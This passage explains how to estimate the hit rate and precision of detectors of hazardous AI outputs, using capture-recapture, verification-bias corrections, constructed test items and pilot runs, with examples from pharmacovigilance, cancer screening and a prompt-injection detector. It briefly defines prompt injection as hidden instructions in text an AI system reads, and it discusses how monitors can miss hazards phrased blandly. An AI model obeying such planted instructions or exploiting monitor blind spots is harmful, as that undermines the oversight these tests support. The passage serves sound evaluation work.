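A second detector can also search for hazards that the detector under test misses. Suppose it catches 60% of hazards, has a 1% false-alarm rate, and errs independently of the first. People label everything that either detector flags, about 21,000 outputs. The second detector catches 600 hazards, and the first catches 540 of those, so the first detector's hit rate is 540/600, or 90%. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of an animal population from how many marked animals they recapture.

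The estimate is too high if the detectors tend to miss the same hazards. If the second detector caught 540 of the 900 hazards that the first caught, but only 20 of the 100 that the first missed, the first detector's hit rate would appear to be 540/560, or 96%, instead of 90%. Two detectors built on the same language model could easily behave like this.

Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports*, show how much a measured hit rate depends on who or what found the known cases. They tested software that looks for duplicate reports in the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects. Duplicates are so rare among all possible pairs of reports that the researchers call finding a representative set by random sampling "intractable". They measured precision by labelling random pairs that the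 software had flagged, and for medicines it was 54%. They measured the hit rate on five separate sets of known duplicates, and for medicines it ranged from 40% to 86%.

Each test set was biased in its own way, and using only one would have hidden these differences. Barrett and colleagues had found some of their own pairs with earlier versions of the software. One set from the US Food and Drug Administration came from the agency's own duplicate detector. Three others came partly from a field that records a report's earlier case number. The new software also uses that field as a clue, so Barrett and colleagues had to allow for this in their evaluation.

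Testers can check for shared blind spots by sampling the outputs that neither detector flagged. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a version of the Begg-Greenes correction for patients who have had two or three screening tests. It estimates the share of true cases separately for each combination of results. Both detectors still pass about 979,000 outputs, of which perhaps 40 are hazardous, so a sample of 1,000 would again almost always contain no hazards.

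### Constructed hazards

The easiest way to get hazardous outputs is to write them or prompt a model until it produces them. With 1,000 of these constructed hazards, the standard error of a 90% hit rate is about one percentage point. But this hit rate is for constructed hazards, which may be easier to catch than those in ordinary traffic.

*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) measured how results varied by type of test item for a detector of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. The detector caught 86% of the original malicious items, 97% of those that the test's makers had transformed, and 99.9% of the synthetic ones. The overall figure of 95% therefore depended on how many items of each kind the test contained. The false-alarm rate also depended on the mix, because the detector flagged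 20% of the original harmless items but only 3% of those that the makers had wrapped in extra text.

Collot and colleagues mention a similar trade-off in building a labelled set for automated judges. Adding rare violations makes the set less like the outputs the judge will score in use, while discarding safe answers to balance the set wastes expensive labels.

Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn that a test set can make a detector of rare events look too good if its mix of positives and negatives is unrealistic or if it lacks difficult positives. Testers can correct for an unrealistic mix by recalculating precision and F1 for the expected base rate. A lack of difficult positives is worse because it inflates the hit rate itself, and testers cannot make up for the missing cases by reweighting the ones they have.

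In the RARE25 challenge, research teams built systems to spot early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, and the organisers tested the systems on images with a realistic share of cases. According to *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), several teams had strong ranking scores, but every team's precision was below 4% at the high hit rate the organisers required.

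Norén and colleagues propose adding a structured examination of individual cases to the statistics. In the Uppsala Monitoring Centre podcast interview *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 2*, Norén recommends looking at correct detections as well as both kinds of error, because a system may be solving only the very simple problems. For a hazard detector, a tester could read the constructed hazards it caught and count how many state their purpose openly. If nearly all do, a hit rate of 99% is weak evidence of how well the detector catches hazards in bland wording.

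Norén also says that a test set enriched with positives is "no longer like reality", and advises users to run a pilot on their own data. A pilot on 100,000 outputs at a base rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,100 flags, enough to measure precision within a few weeks of ordinary review. The detector would also miss about ten hazards, which reviewers could find only by searching the other 98,900 outputs.
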